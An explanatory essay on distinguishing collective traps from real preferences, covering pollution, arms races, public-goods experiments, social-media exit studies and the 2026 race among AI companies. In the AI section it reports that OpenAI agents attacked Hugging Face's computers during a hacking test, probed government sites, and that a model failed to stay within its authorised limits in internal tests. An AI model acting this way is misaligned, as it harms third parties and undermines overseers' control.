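Telling an interviewer that you would give up 1 per cent of your income costs nothing, so Andre and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour in a sample of about 2,000 Americans, who also decided how much real money to donate to a climate charity. Those who said they would contribute 1 per cent gave 43 per cent more than those who said they wouldn't. They were also more likely to report avoiding cars and planes or eating less meat.

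So the answers carry some information, but the willing people gave only 43 per cent more on average than the unwilling, a smaller difference than "yes" and "no" suggest. The test was limited to one rich country, and it can't show that 69 per cent of the world would really pay. In Kenya, households said clean water was worth substantially more to them than their walks to collect it implied.

People may also support a policy more readily than they act on their own. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study of 63 countries, found that average support for climate policies was 72 per cent, while 57 per cent of people were willing to share information about climate change on social media. Sharing takes little effort, though it does mean taking a position in front of friends.

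People may be sincere even when their actions don't match their words. Someone might gladly pay 1 per cent as part of a worldwide levy but see no point in paying it alone. The interviewers didn't say whether anybody else would contribute, so she could honestly have answered yes or no. Answers would be easier to interpret if the offer bound everyone to pay.

### Some people gain from pollution

Even if most people want cleaner air or water, some may be better off with the pollution. In that case the pollution reflects a conflict of interests, which a vote or a survey average can hide.

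This can happen within a single home. In Bangladesh, women have a stronger preference than men for stoves that produce less smoke, but men often manage the money, so many women who want such a stove can't buy one. A learner that treats the household as a single agent will infer the preferences of whoever controls the money, and may misjudge what the women and children who spend the most time near the stove want.

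Rivers are a clearer case, because waste flows in only one direction. Greenstone and Jack review evidence that rivers are dirtier just upstream of international borders. In Brazil, too, river pollution within a district is highest just before the river enters the next one. People upstream keep the benefits of activities whose waste flows to people downstream.

Suppose a town saves 10 by dumping waste in a river, which costs the next town 30. A ban would leave the upstream town 10 worse off, so the two towns don't share an interest in a clean river. But if the downstream town paid the upstream town 20 to stop, each would be 10 better off. Whether the dirty river is a trap therefore depends on whether such a deal is feasible. Greenstone and Jack note that such private bargains are unlikely when it isn't clear who has rights over the resource. If the dumping cost the downstream town only 6,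 no payment would make both towns better off, even if people downstream disliked the smell.

It can be hard to tell who gains from corrupt emissions testing, because a driver may pay the same bribe whether she gains or loses. In Mexico City, at least 9.6 per cent of the owners of old cars paid bribes of about $20 to pass the test. A driver who pays the bribe reveals that passing honestly would have cost her more than that. If the repair would cost $30 and she would value the cleaner air from honest testing of every car at $100, she is in the same position as the households in the smoky town. If the repair would cost $500, she gains from the corruption while her neighbours breathe dirtier air.

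A higher authority can sometimes change local officials' incentives. When China began to reward them for reducing pollution along the boundaries between their jurisdictions, they made progress on pollution that each had previously treated as another jurisdiction's responsibility. Their earlier inaction was very weak evidence of what people on either side of the boundary wanted, because it reflected what would get officials promoted.

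## What do arms races reveal about the states and companies in them?

People often underestimate how many of their neighbours would pay to slow climate change. Governments in an arms race have a stronger reason to judge one another correctly, since a mistake could get them invaded, and they study each other's weapons for signs of what the other side wants. If one government buys weapons because it wrongly concludes that another is aggressive, the other sees those weapons and may draw the same wrong conclusion about the first.

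### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes a problem that can arise even when every state is content with its borders. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on her windows without threatening her neighbors, but Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same ships could raid any coast in the world.

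Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked how vulnerable Germany's colonies and trade were to British ships.

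He also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A railway built by Britain alone would give it a defensive advantage, and one built by Russia alone would give Russia an offensive advantage. If both built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. It shows how the army ranked three of the four outcomes, but not whether the army would have preferred no railways to two.

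### Three reasons for the same build-up

Two states that expect each other to arm will both arm under any of these rankings.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Neither arms | Only we arm | Both arm | Only they arm |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only we arm | Neither arms | Both arm | Only they arm |
| Wanting superiority | Only we arm | Both arm | Neither arms | Only they arm |

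The first two rankings have the same structure as Ana and Ben's two games, and if each state holds one or the other, the race is a trap. A state holds the third ranking if it expects to win the race and would rather run it than have both sides disarm. If either state holds this ranking, the race isn't a trap, however much the other state dislikes it.

An observer could in principle tell the assurance game from the prisoner's dilemma by seeing what a state does when its rival disarms, but during an arms race nobody disarms. Even if a rival did disarm, the state's response wouldn't distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from a wish for superiority, because a state with either set of preferences arms whatever its rival does. The trapped herders and the contented ones made the same choices in the same way.

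A race can also start when almost everyone would most like neither side to arm. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström analyse two players who don't know each other's inclination to arm. There is a small chance that either player wants new weapons whatever the other does. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium.

To see how this can happen, imagine picking two governments at random from a hundred:

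- 5 always arm.
- 10 arm if they think the chance that the other will arm is above 4 per cent.
- 20 arm if they think it is above 14 per cent.
- 65 arm if they think it is above 30 per cent.

With those five armed, the chance is at least 5 per cent, which is enough for the next ten to arm. That raises the chance to 15 per cent, so the next twenty arm. At 35 per cent the rest arm too, though 95 of the hundred would most prefer that nobody did.

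All this treats a state as one decision-maker, which can mislead, as it did with households. Jervis notes that a military-industrial complex may value arms for their own sake. A country can then keep buying weapons that neither its voters nor its diplomats want.

### How much does a new weapon reveal?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its neighbour is aggressive, and an 80 per cent chance that it is peaceful but possibly afraid. An aggressive neighbour would build new missiles 95 per cent of the time, and a peaceful one 80 per cent of the time. The neighbour builds missiles. The chance that it is aggressive is now

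(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.83, or about 23 per cent.

So the missiles have raised the estimated chance that the neighbour is aggressive by only three points, from 20 per cent to about 23. Restraint would have changed the estimate more, lowering it to about 6 per cent, because an aggressive neighbour refrains 5 per cent of the time and a peaceful one 20 per cent.

These results depend heavily on how often the government thinks a peaceful state would arm.

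| Chance that a peaceful neighbour arms | Chance of aggression if it arms | Chance of aggression if it refrains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 80% | 23% | 6% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

A government that doesn't realise its own weapons are frightening will reason as in the top row, because it can't see why a peaceful neighbour would arm. Jervis gives an example from 1949, when the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any nation claiming the treaty that created NATO was directed against it should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one is chasing them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. If they were right, a Soviet objection to the treaty would be strong evidence of Soviet aggression, but it would be weak evidence if the Soviet Union might honestly have feared an American attack.

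American officers later became more open to this possibility. In a survey that Jervis cites, 36 per cent of them thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

But a government can also be too ready to explain weapons by fear. The government in the bottom row expects peaceful states to arm as often as aggressive ones, so no build-up can change its mind. Jervis thinks Britain made this kind of mistake in the 1930s by treating Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. He attributes the mistake partly to what the British believed had caused the First World War.

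Some increase in suspicion is reasonable. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) showed that a build-up can make rational observers more afraid even if they have no psychological bias. The rise from 20 to 23 per cent is a small example. But a government can become too suspicious by counting the same evidence repeatedly. If the neighbour arms for ten years and the government treats each year as new evidence, its estimate climbs to 58 per cent. However, a state that was afraid last year is probably still afraid this year. If the peaceful states that arm stay afraid throughout, and aggressive states are just as consistent, ten years of arming are no stronger evidence than one, and the estimate should stay at 23 per cent.

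### When restraint is informative

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that peaceful states can convince each other of their aims by taking steps that an aggressive state would find too risky to imitate. This works if peaceful states are more willing than aggressive ones to take a risk for the sake of cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a two-round version. Each state knows its own aims but not the other's, and in each round both choose at the same time whether to arm or hold back. Their second-round payoffs are as follows.

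| | Peaceful state | Aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2 | 1 |
| Only it arms | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| Only the other arms | −1 | −1 |

Both kinds of state lose equally if a rival takes advantage of them, but only the aggressive kind gains by taking advantage of a rival.

Suppose each state thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is peaceful. If they had only one decision to make, a peaceful state would expect 0 from restraint and 0.33 from arming, so two peaceful states would both arm. An earlier round can prevent this if the stakes are right. The next table gives a state's expected total over both rounds, assuming the other side treats restraint in the first round as a sign of peaceful aims.

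| First-round stakes, compared with the second | Peaceful state: restrain / arm | Aggressive state: restrain / arm |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth as high | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.60 / 0.13 |
| Equal | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| Three times as high | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 |

When the stakes are low, an aggressive state also does better by holding back, because it can win the other's trust by giving up little and then exploit that trust in the second round. Restraint therefore doesn't distinguish it from a peaceful state. When the stakes are very high, even a peaceful state won't risk holding back. Between these extremes, only the peaceful state holds back, so restraint shows that a state is peaceful.

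Kydd later argued that peaceful states can always find such a signal, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". That is true with these payoffs, but finding one gets harder as mistrust grows. If each state sees a one in three chance that the other is peaceful, the first-round stakes can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2 times the second-round stakes. If the chance is one in ten, the first-round stakes must be between 0.2 and 0.25 times the second-round stakes, so two frightened governments would have to judge the size of the gesture very accurately.

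Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, and a government that could no longer afford its army might have made the same cut whatever its aims.

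### Testing reassurance in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them students at Purdue University. They paired participants at random and gave each person a peaceful or aggressive set of payments. Each player knew the probability that the other was peaceful (one third, one half or two thirds). After seeing the other's first-round choice, each player guessed whether the other was peaceful or aggressive, then chose again.

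Restraint was stronger evidence that a player was peaceful when the stakes were higher. Peaceful players accounted for less than 60 per cent of first-round restraint at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players understood this and became more trusting after seeing restraint at higher stakes. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

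But they cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When the initial chance that the other player was peaceful was one in three, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at intermediate stakes. This gives some support to offensive realism, a school of thought in international relations that holds that states must assume the worst about one another. The players did poorly even though the researchers told them exactly what each type wanted and how common it was, which a real government would have to work out. On the other hand, they were students playing for a dollar a round, without the diplomats, spies and decades of experience with each other that governments have.

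### What political leaders said they wanted

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) examined how leaders on each side ranked the four outcomes. Plous, a psychologist, surveyed the United States Senate and people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public statements by politicians in both countries. Researchers had usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous concluded that it might be better described as a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides see the payoffs differently and both are wrong about them.

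Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gives three conditions for a perceptual dilemma, which imply the following rankings for each side.

| Outcome | Where a side ranks it | Where it thinks the other side ranks it |
|---|---|---|
| Both reduce their arms | First | Not first |
| Only this side arms | Second or third | Not first |
| Both arm | Second or third | Not first |
| Only the other side arms | Last | First |

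Each side would most prefer that neither arm, as in the assurance game, but believes that the other wants to be the only one armed. That belief makes arming sensible, and each side's arming then seems to confirm the other's belief.

The surveys are weaker evidence than the table suggests. A senator has good reason to say he wants both sides to disarm. The Soviet answers in 1985 came from stand-ins. For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred. These politicians had less reason to flatter either superpower, but they may have based their estimates on the same public speeches.

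Plous also thought that both sides' preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and that the perceptual dilemma fitted the later years better. If so, the superpowers kept arming under both sets of preferences, and nobody could have told from their warhead counts when the preferences changed.

Unilateral gestures might have revealed what each side wanted. In a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) put people in a simulated arms race, set up as either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. After a series of disarmament initiatives, people in the perceptual dilemma became significantly more cooperative than those in the prisoner's dilemma. Both groups kept competing against a strategy that maintained the status quo. Plous therefore recommended a clear series of initiatives with a time limit. If the other side reciprocates, it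 probably didn't want to be the only one armed, and the time limit keeps the losses small if it doesn't reciprocate.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the caps. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the caps for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. No new treaty followed, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in decades.

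Jervis argued that inspections help states that would cooperate if they expected their rivals to do the same, because inspections relieve immediate fears and give early warning. Without inspections, each government has to rely more on its own intelligence about its rival's forces and on its assumptions about why the rival is arming.

Restraint could now be more informative than it was under the treaty. While the treaty was in force, a country may have stayed under the cap only because it had made a promise it couldn't easily break. Staying under the cap is now a choice, though not necessarily a gesture of goodwill, since new warheads and missiles are expensive and take years to deploy.

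A build-up would also be hard to interpret because China has been expanding its own arsenal. If the United States added warheads, Russia could not tell from the warheads alone whether they were meant to deter China or Russia.

### Racing to build AI

Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar problem. Each can see what its rivals build and spend, but has to guess whether they would slow down if others did. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that those four companies' planned investment was 77 per cent higher than the year before.

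In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A company that wanted everybody to slow down but was afraid to be the only one would do this, and so would a company that wanted to win. By Kydd's standard, a pause by a company with a long lead reveals little, because even an ambitious company could pause and still stay ahead. A pause that let a rival overtake it would reveal much more, and Anthropic no longer promises that kind. The change also illustrates Jervis's point that leaders who sincerely favour restraint can't bind themselves or their successors to it.

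Calls for a slower pace nevertheless grew louder. A letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, posted "Dario is right".

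Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and on 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The launches are weak evidence that the companies didn't mean what they said, because a company that wants a joint slowdown but doesn't yet have one would also keep releasing models. The missiles were equally weak evidence of what the states wanted.

The argument changes if a company believes that a race could kill everyone. Jervis points out that when mutual arming is the worst outcome for both sides, they are playing a different game, Chicken, in which a player who is sure that the other will arm does better by holding back. So if a company thought that its own restraint would prevent the catastrophe, it should stop even if its rivals didn't. But if it thought that the others would carry on and the danger would be nearly the same, or greater if they were less careful, it would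 be in the same position as a household in the smoky town.

### Which acts were costly enough?

Altman and Musk risked almost nothing by agreeing with an essay, so their endorsements are weak evidence of what their companies would do. Letting in outside evaluators is riskier because they might find something embarrassing or leak a secret, and a company that planned to ignore risks would have more to hide. This commitment is more informative if the evaluators can publish what they find without the company's permission. Like arms inspections, outside evaluation lets others see how fast a company is moving but doesn't slow it down.

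OpenAI gave up more than this when it interrupted its own work. In July, a group of its agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios (2026), *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of those models again and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press (2026), *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal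 safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These decisions delayed a product while competitors were launching theirs. They're good evidence that OpenAI doesn't want to release a model it can't control, but much weaker evidence that it would give up a competitive advantage for the common good, because a purely selfish company would also hold back a model that might expose it to lawsuits and investigations. To learn whether a company would do that, we would need to see it delay a model that worked well and would have made money.

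### Could the motive be commercial?

Anthropic and OpenAI had business reasons to favour a slower pace. When Amodei published his essay, their models shared first place in a widely used ranking (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). An agreement to go slowly would help preserve that lead and save both companies money on computing. Anthropic also sells its models partly on its reputation for care.

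A commercial motive can explain nearly any position on a slowdown. The leaders might want one to stay ahead, and a company that was behind might want one to catch up. In August, Musk's company had claimed only to match models that OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced by the time he endorsed the essay. A company that was behind might also oppose a slowdown because it would preserve the existing ranking. Since self-interest could explain either position, learning that a company would gain from its position shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of its sincerity. It would count against companies' sincerity if they endorsed every measure that required little sacrifice and refused all the others. The pauses at OpenAI don't fit that pattern perfectly, but they came after accidents.

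Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with Amodei. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model. If a company suffers all the harm from its own accidents, it has reason enough to be careful without an agreement with its rivals. His argument is weaker where the harm falls on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and stronger if a slowdown would mainly keep useful products from the public. Like Olson's competing firms, AI companies could be trapped in a race that most of their customers welcome.

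President Trump rejected a slowdown more bluntly. He vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, and said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His words fit two explanations. He may rank a race that America wins above a joint slowdown, in which case the race isn't a trap for him, or he may fear what China would do if America slowed down alone. In late September, his government also agreed to hold talks on AI with China, which would suit someone who feared a race or someone who wanted to watch a rival more closely.

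On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). Supporters and opponents of a slowdown both signed it, so the signatures don't show who supports one. Similarly, peaceful and aggressive states can't be distinguished by their restraint when the stakes are low, because both restrain themselves.

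## What further evidence separates a trap from a preference?

Most of the evidence from arms races, roads and fishing grounds shows what governments, companies or people choose to do while everyone else's conduct stays fixed. A learner also needs to know what they would choose if a single decision determined what everybody did.

### The households vote

Suppose the town of 100 households votes on banning the dirty fuel. The harm that each chimney does to a household, d, may differ between households. Under the ban, a household loses its saving of 10 but escapes the smoke of 100 chimneys, so it gains 100d − 10 and votes yes if its d is above 0.1. Its decision to burn already shows that its d is below 10. If every household burns and a majority votes for the ban, every household in that majority has a d between 0.1 and 10, and burning is a trap for them.

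The learner needs both facts, because a household with a d of 12 would also vote for the ban but would have stopped burning without one.

The vote also distinguishes between two towns that stopped burning at the same fuel price, the trapped one where d was 1 and the cooperating one where d was 0.01. With the saving back at 10, a ban leaves each household in the trapped town better off by 90 and each household in the cooperating town worse off by 9. Sprumont's theorem about two agents doesn't rule this out, because his observer could place Ana and Ben under any restriction but never let them choose which one to live under.

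A vote, though, shows how many households favor a ban, not how much each one gains or loses. Suppose 51 households have a d of 1 and the other 49 have a d of 0.05. The ban passes, leaving each supporter 90 better off and each opponent 5 worse off. If each supporter paid 5, they could fully compensate the opponents. If the supporters' d were only 0.11, the vote would still be 51 to 49, but each supporter would gain just 1. Their total gain of 51 wouldn't cover the opponents' total loss of 245.

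A learner could tell these cases apart by asking each household for the least money it would accept to give up the dirty fuel alone, and the most it would pay for everyone to give it up. For a household with a d of 1, these sums are 9 and 90. The first depends only on the harm from the household's own chimney, while the second also depends on the harm from its neighbours' chimneys. A learner with both sums therefore no longer has to assume that all smoke does equal harm.

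### What students would pay to leave together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to give both kinds of sum for TikTok and Instagram, which many people use partly because their friends do.

Let u(1, X) be a student's well-being if she uses an app that a share X of other people use, and u(0, X) her well-being if she doesn't use it. Economists usually measure the value of a free app to her as u(1, X) − u(0, X), which is what she would lose if only she left. The value to her of the app existing is u(1, X) − u(0, 0), because without the app nobody would be on it. The two are equal only if other people's use makes no difference to someone who stays off. If being left out is unpleasant enough, the first value can be positive and the second negative, in which case she uses the app but wishes it didn't exist.

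The experiment had three main steps, each about deactivating an account for four weeks:

1. A student states how much she would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stays.
2. She states how much she would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at her university to leave for money.
3. She chooses between everyone taking part leaving, herself included, and everyone staying. Further choices then add money to the option she rejected, to find out how strong her preference is.

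The researchers gave students a reason to answer the first step honestly. A computer would draw a sum at random, and a student selected for the study would receive that sum if it was at least what she had asked for. Suppose she needs $50 but asks for $80. She gains nothing if the draw is $100, since she gets $100 either way, and she misses a deal she would have accepted if the draw is $60. In the third step, a student pays for a joint exit by turning down money offered for keeping things as they are. If she was the one whose choice counted and she then went back to the app, the exit would end for everybody and she would get nothing.

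| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if the others had been asked too | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment offered for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who chose everyone leaving | 60% | 46% |
| Share who said they'd prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

These figures cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. A learner given only the first row would infer that the apps were making students better off, which would be wrong for most of these TikTok users.

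The evidence that Instagram is a trap is weaker. The median user would have needed to be paid $10 to accept everyone leaving, and users' average valuation of the platform is negative because those who disliked it tended to feel more strongly. Neither platform traps the whole campus, since many students like things as they are. But students who don't use the apps would also pay for everyone to leave, on average $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, so those who gain from a joint exit could in principle compensate those who lose.

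The second row suggests that a promise from others to leave wouldn't be enough. About 70 per cent of users still wanted money to leave after hearing that the others had been asked. That looks more like the prisoner's dilemma than the assurance game, although these users may have expected many of the others to refuse.

Some students said they found the apps addictive, so they may have wanted help to quit more than they wanted their friends to quit. But the offer to quit on their own would have given them that help, and they still asked to be paid to accept it. Students might also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies. The researchers checked this by running the same experiment on navigation apps, whose non-users miss little when other people use them. On average, students wanted those apps to exist.

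The largest weakness is that no campus left either platform. The researchers had said they would carry out the joint exit at a university if they recruited two thirds of its students, but they did not reach that share at any university. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that this approaches deception. Students in the Instagram part of the study put the chance of a joint exit at 45 per cent on average, so most of them probably took the choice seriously. The participants also selected themselves. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and among the Instagram users who declined, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who accepted.

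The last two rows of the table rank the platforms in opposite orders. TikTok traps a larger share of its users when measured by the choices with money attached, but a larger share of Instagram users said they'd prefer a world without their platform. The questions differ, as one concerned a campus for four weeks and the other the whole world permanently, but a learner should still be wary of treating either percentage as an exact measure of how many people are trapped.

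### Would you give if others gave?

A joint offer shows whether someone wants everybody to change, but not whether she would change voluntarily once she saw others doing so. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) measured this voluntary response among 140 students in a Zurich laboratory.

Participants played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 to each member. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 and earns the group 1.6. Each member ends with 32 if all four give everything, but only 20 if nobody gives.

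Each participant filled in a table showing how much they would give for each whole-number average the others might give, from 0 to 20. They also named a single contribution without knowing what the others would do. In each group of four, a random draw then picked one member whose table would determine their contribution, while the other three gave the single amounts they had named. Since anyone's table might be used, a selfish participant had a reason to write zero in every row.

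Only 23 per cent did so. Another 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. A further 12 per cent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and the remaining 10 per cent fitted no pattern.

The same people also played ten ordinary rounds in changing groups. They gave about 8 tokens on average at first, and then less and less. The tables suggest that giving declined because most conditional cooperators don't fully match what others give, though an observer of the later rounds might think that nearly everyone was a free rider. Averaged over all participants, the tables come to about 1 token plus 0.425 of a token for each token the others give. If everyone followed that rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, giving would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. Fischbacher and Gächter found through simulations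 that growing pessimism about other people couldn't have caused the decline without this imperfect matching.

In the smoky town, a learner could ask each household whether it would burn clean fuel if 25, 50 or 75 of its neighbours did. If a household says yes at 75, a liking for smoke doesn't explain why it burns smoky fuel now. But a household that says no every time may still be trapped. If its d is 1 and it has no concern for its neighbours, it does better by burning smoky fuel no matter what they do, yet it would still vote for a ban.

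### Generosity towards computers

These tables may not measure preferences alone. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, which can't benefit from anyone's generosity. The participants divided into the same types as people who play with one another. Some may have thought that matching the others' contributions would earn them more money.

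Burton-Chellew and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022). Each of 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that contributed at random.

| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
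| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Just 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would. If people were equally confused in both versions, concern for others accounts for only 0.8 of the 6.8 tokens. (People might also be kind to computers out of habit, but then the same habit could be guiding them with strangers.)

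Better instructions may reduce the confusion. Wang and colleagues ran studies that let participants proceed only after answering a quiz correctly, and reported that at most 4 per cent then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74 per cent of participants in the second of those studies got a different question wrong, about whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others give (it doesn't). Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual instructions, so their results can't show that better instructions reduced confusion.

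Confusion could also explain why giving declines. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated what players learn about their own earnings from what they learn about other players' contributions. Their title states the finding: *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, the players are trapped, at least if they want money, because all of them earn more when everyone gives. But the remedy depends on which side is right. If most people are conditional cooperators, telling them that others are giving should help. If they are confused, they will give less as they come to understand the game, and only an enforceable rule will keep contributions up.

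The computer partners and the navigation apps are both cases where the motive under study should be absent. A learner that relies on what people say about hypothetical situations should include such a case as a test. The students passed this test when they wanted to keep their maps, but the contribution tables did much worse.

### What can go wrong with each kind of evidence

Confusion can affect any answer about a situation people haven't experienced. Three other problems are strategic answers, fear of change, and preferences that adapt to a new rule.

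| Evidence | Strategic answers | Fear of change | Preferences that adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | People who expect to evade a ban may vote for it | People who doubt a ban will work may vote against it | A second vote may reflect new habits |
| Joint offers with money | Little to gain by lying if a random draw sets the price | People may want extra to give up what they have | A short trial may end before people adjust |
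| Conditional choices | People may promise more to draw others in | People may not believe that others would change | Willingness to match may change with experience |
| Changes of rules | People may change their behaviour to influence whether a trial continues | A smaller problem, since people see the results | The rule may create the preference it seems to reveal |
| Plain speech | Saying yes costs nothing | People may defend what they know | People may grow attached to the new rule |

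How a household votes on a ban depends on whether it expects people to obey. If it expects its neighbours to obey and plans to go on burning in secret, it keeps its saving and escapes the smoke of 99 chimneys. It gains 99d, so it votes yes at any d above zero, and even a contented household with a d of 0.01 would vote for the ban. But if a household means to obey and expects only half the town to do so, it votes yes only if its d is above 0.2. At a d of 0.15 it would vote against a ban that, properly enforced, would leave it 5 better off. The learner should therefore ask what people expect to happen after the vote. Some opponents of New York's congestion charge changed their minds when they saw traffic figures.

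Changing the rules can provide evidence of preferences without relying on what people say, as when fishers slowed down after getting guaranteed catch shares. But it can also change what people want. *The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (2021) describes an experiment by Allcott and colleagues in which people who were paid to stay off Facebook reported being happier, and used social media less even after the payments stopped. Their later behaviour fits two explanations. They may always have wanted to use it less and found out that they could, or a habit may have faded, along with the wish it had created.

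Lifting a new rule to see whether people return to their old behavior is a poor check. If the town lifts its ban, every household with a d of 1 will resume burning, because that is again its best choice. A vote on whether to renew the ban would be far more informative, especially if the learner had asked the same households the same question beforehand.

What people say is easy to collect but also easy to distort, whether they are answering a climate survey or giving a speech about peace, and they are more likely to distort it in front of an audience. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models people who adjust what they say in public to become more popular. In a town where complaining about smoke was unpopular, each household might hide its view and take its neighbours' silence for contentment, so the learner should ask households in private.

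These problems don't all bias the evidence in the same direction, so agreement between several kinds of evidence is stronger support than a large amount of one kind. If a household votes for an enforced ban, would pay for it, and votes to keep it a year later, all three are hard to explain unless the household wants cleaner air.

### Two ways of being wrong

If a learner mistakes a trap for a preference, it preserves a harm. In the town where d is 1, this leaves each household 90 worse off. The opposite mistake overrides people who were content, and leaves each household 9 worse off in the town where d is 0.01.

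If these were the only two possibilities, and payoffs were all that mattered, a ban would be worthwhile on average once the chance of a trap was above 1 in 11. If d in the trapped town were instead 0.11, the ban would gain each household only 1, and the chance of a trap would have to be above 9 in 10. The households choose the same fuel in all of these towns, so the learner can't infer from their choice which threshold applies.

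The households' later behaviour won't correct either mistake. If there is no ban, the smoke continues, as the learner expected. Under a ban, households will try to cheat whether or not they wanted it, because cheating gains a household 9 if its d is 1 and 9.99 if its d is 0.01. An official who sees widespread cheating may conclude that the ban is unwanted, and one who expected cheating may ignore people who don't want the ban.

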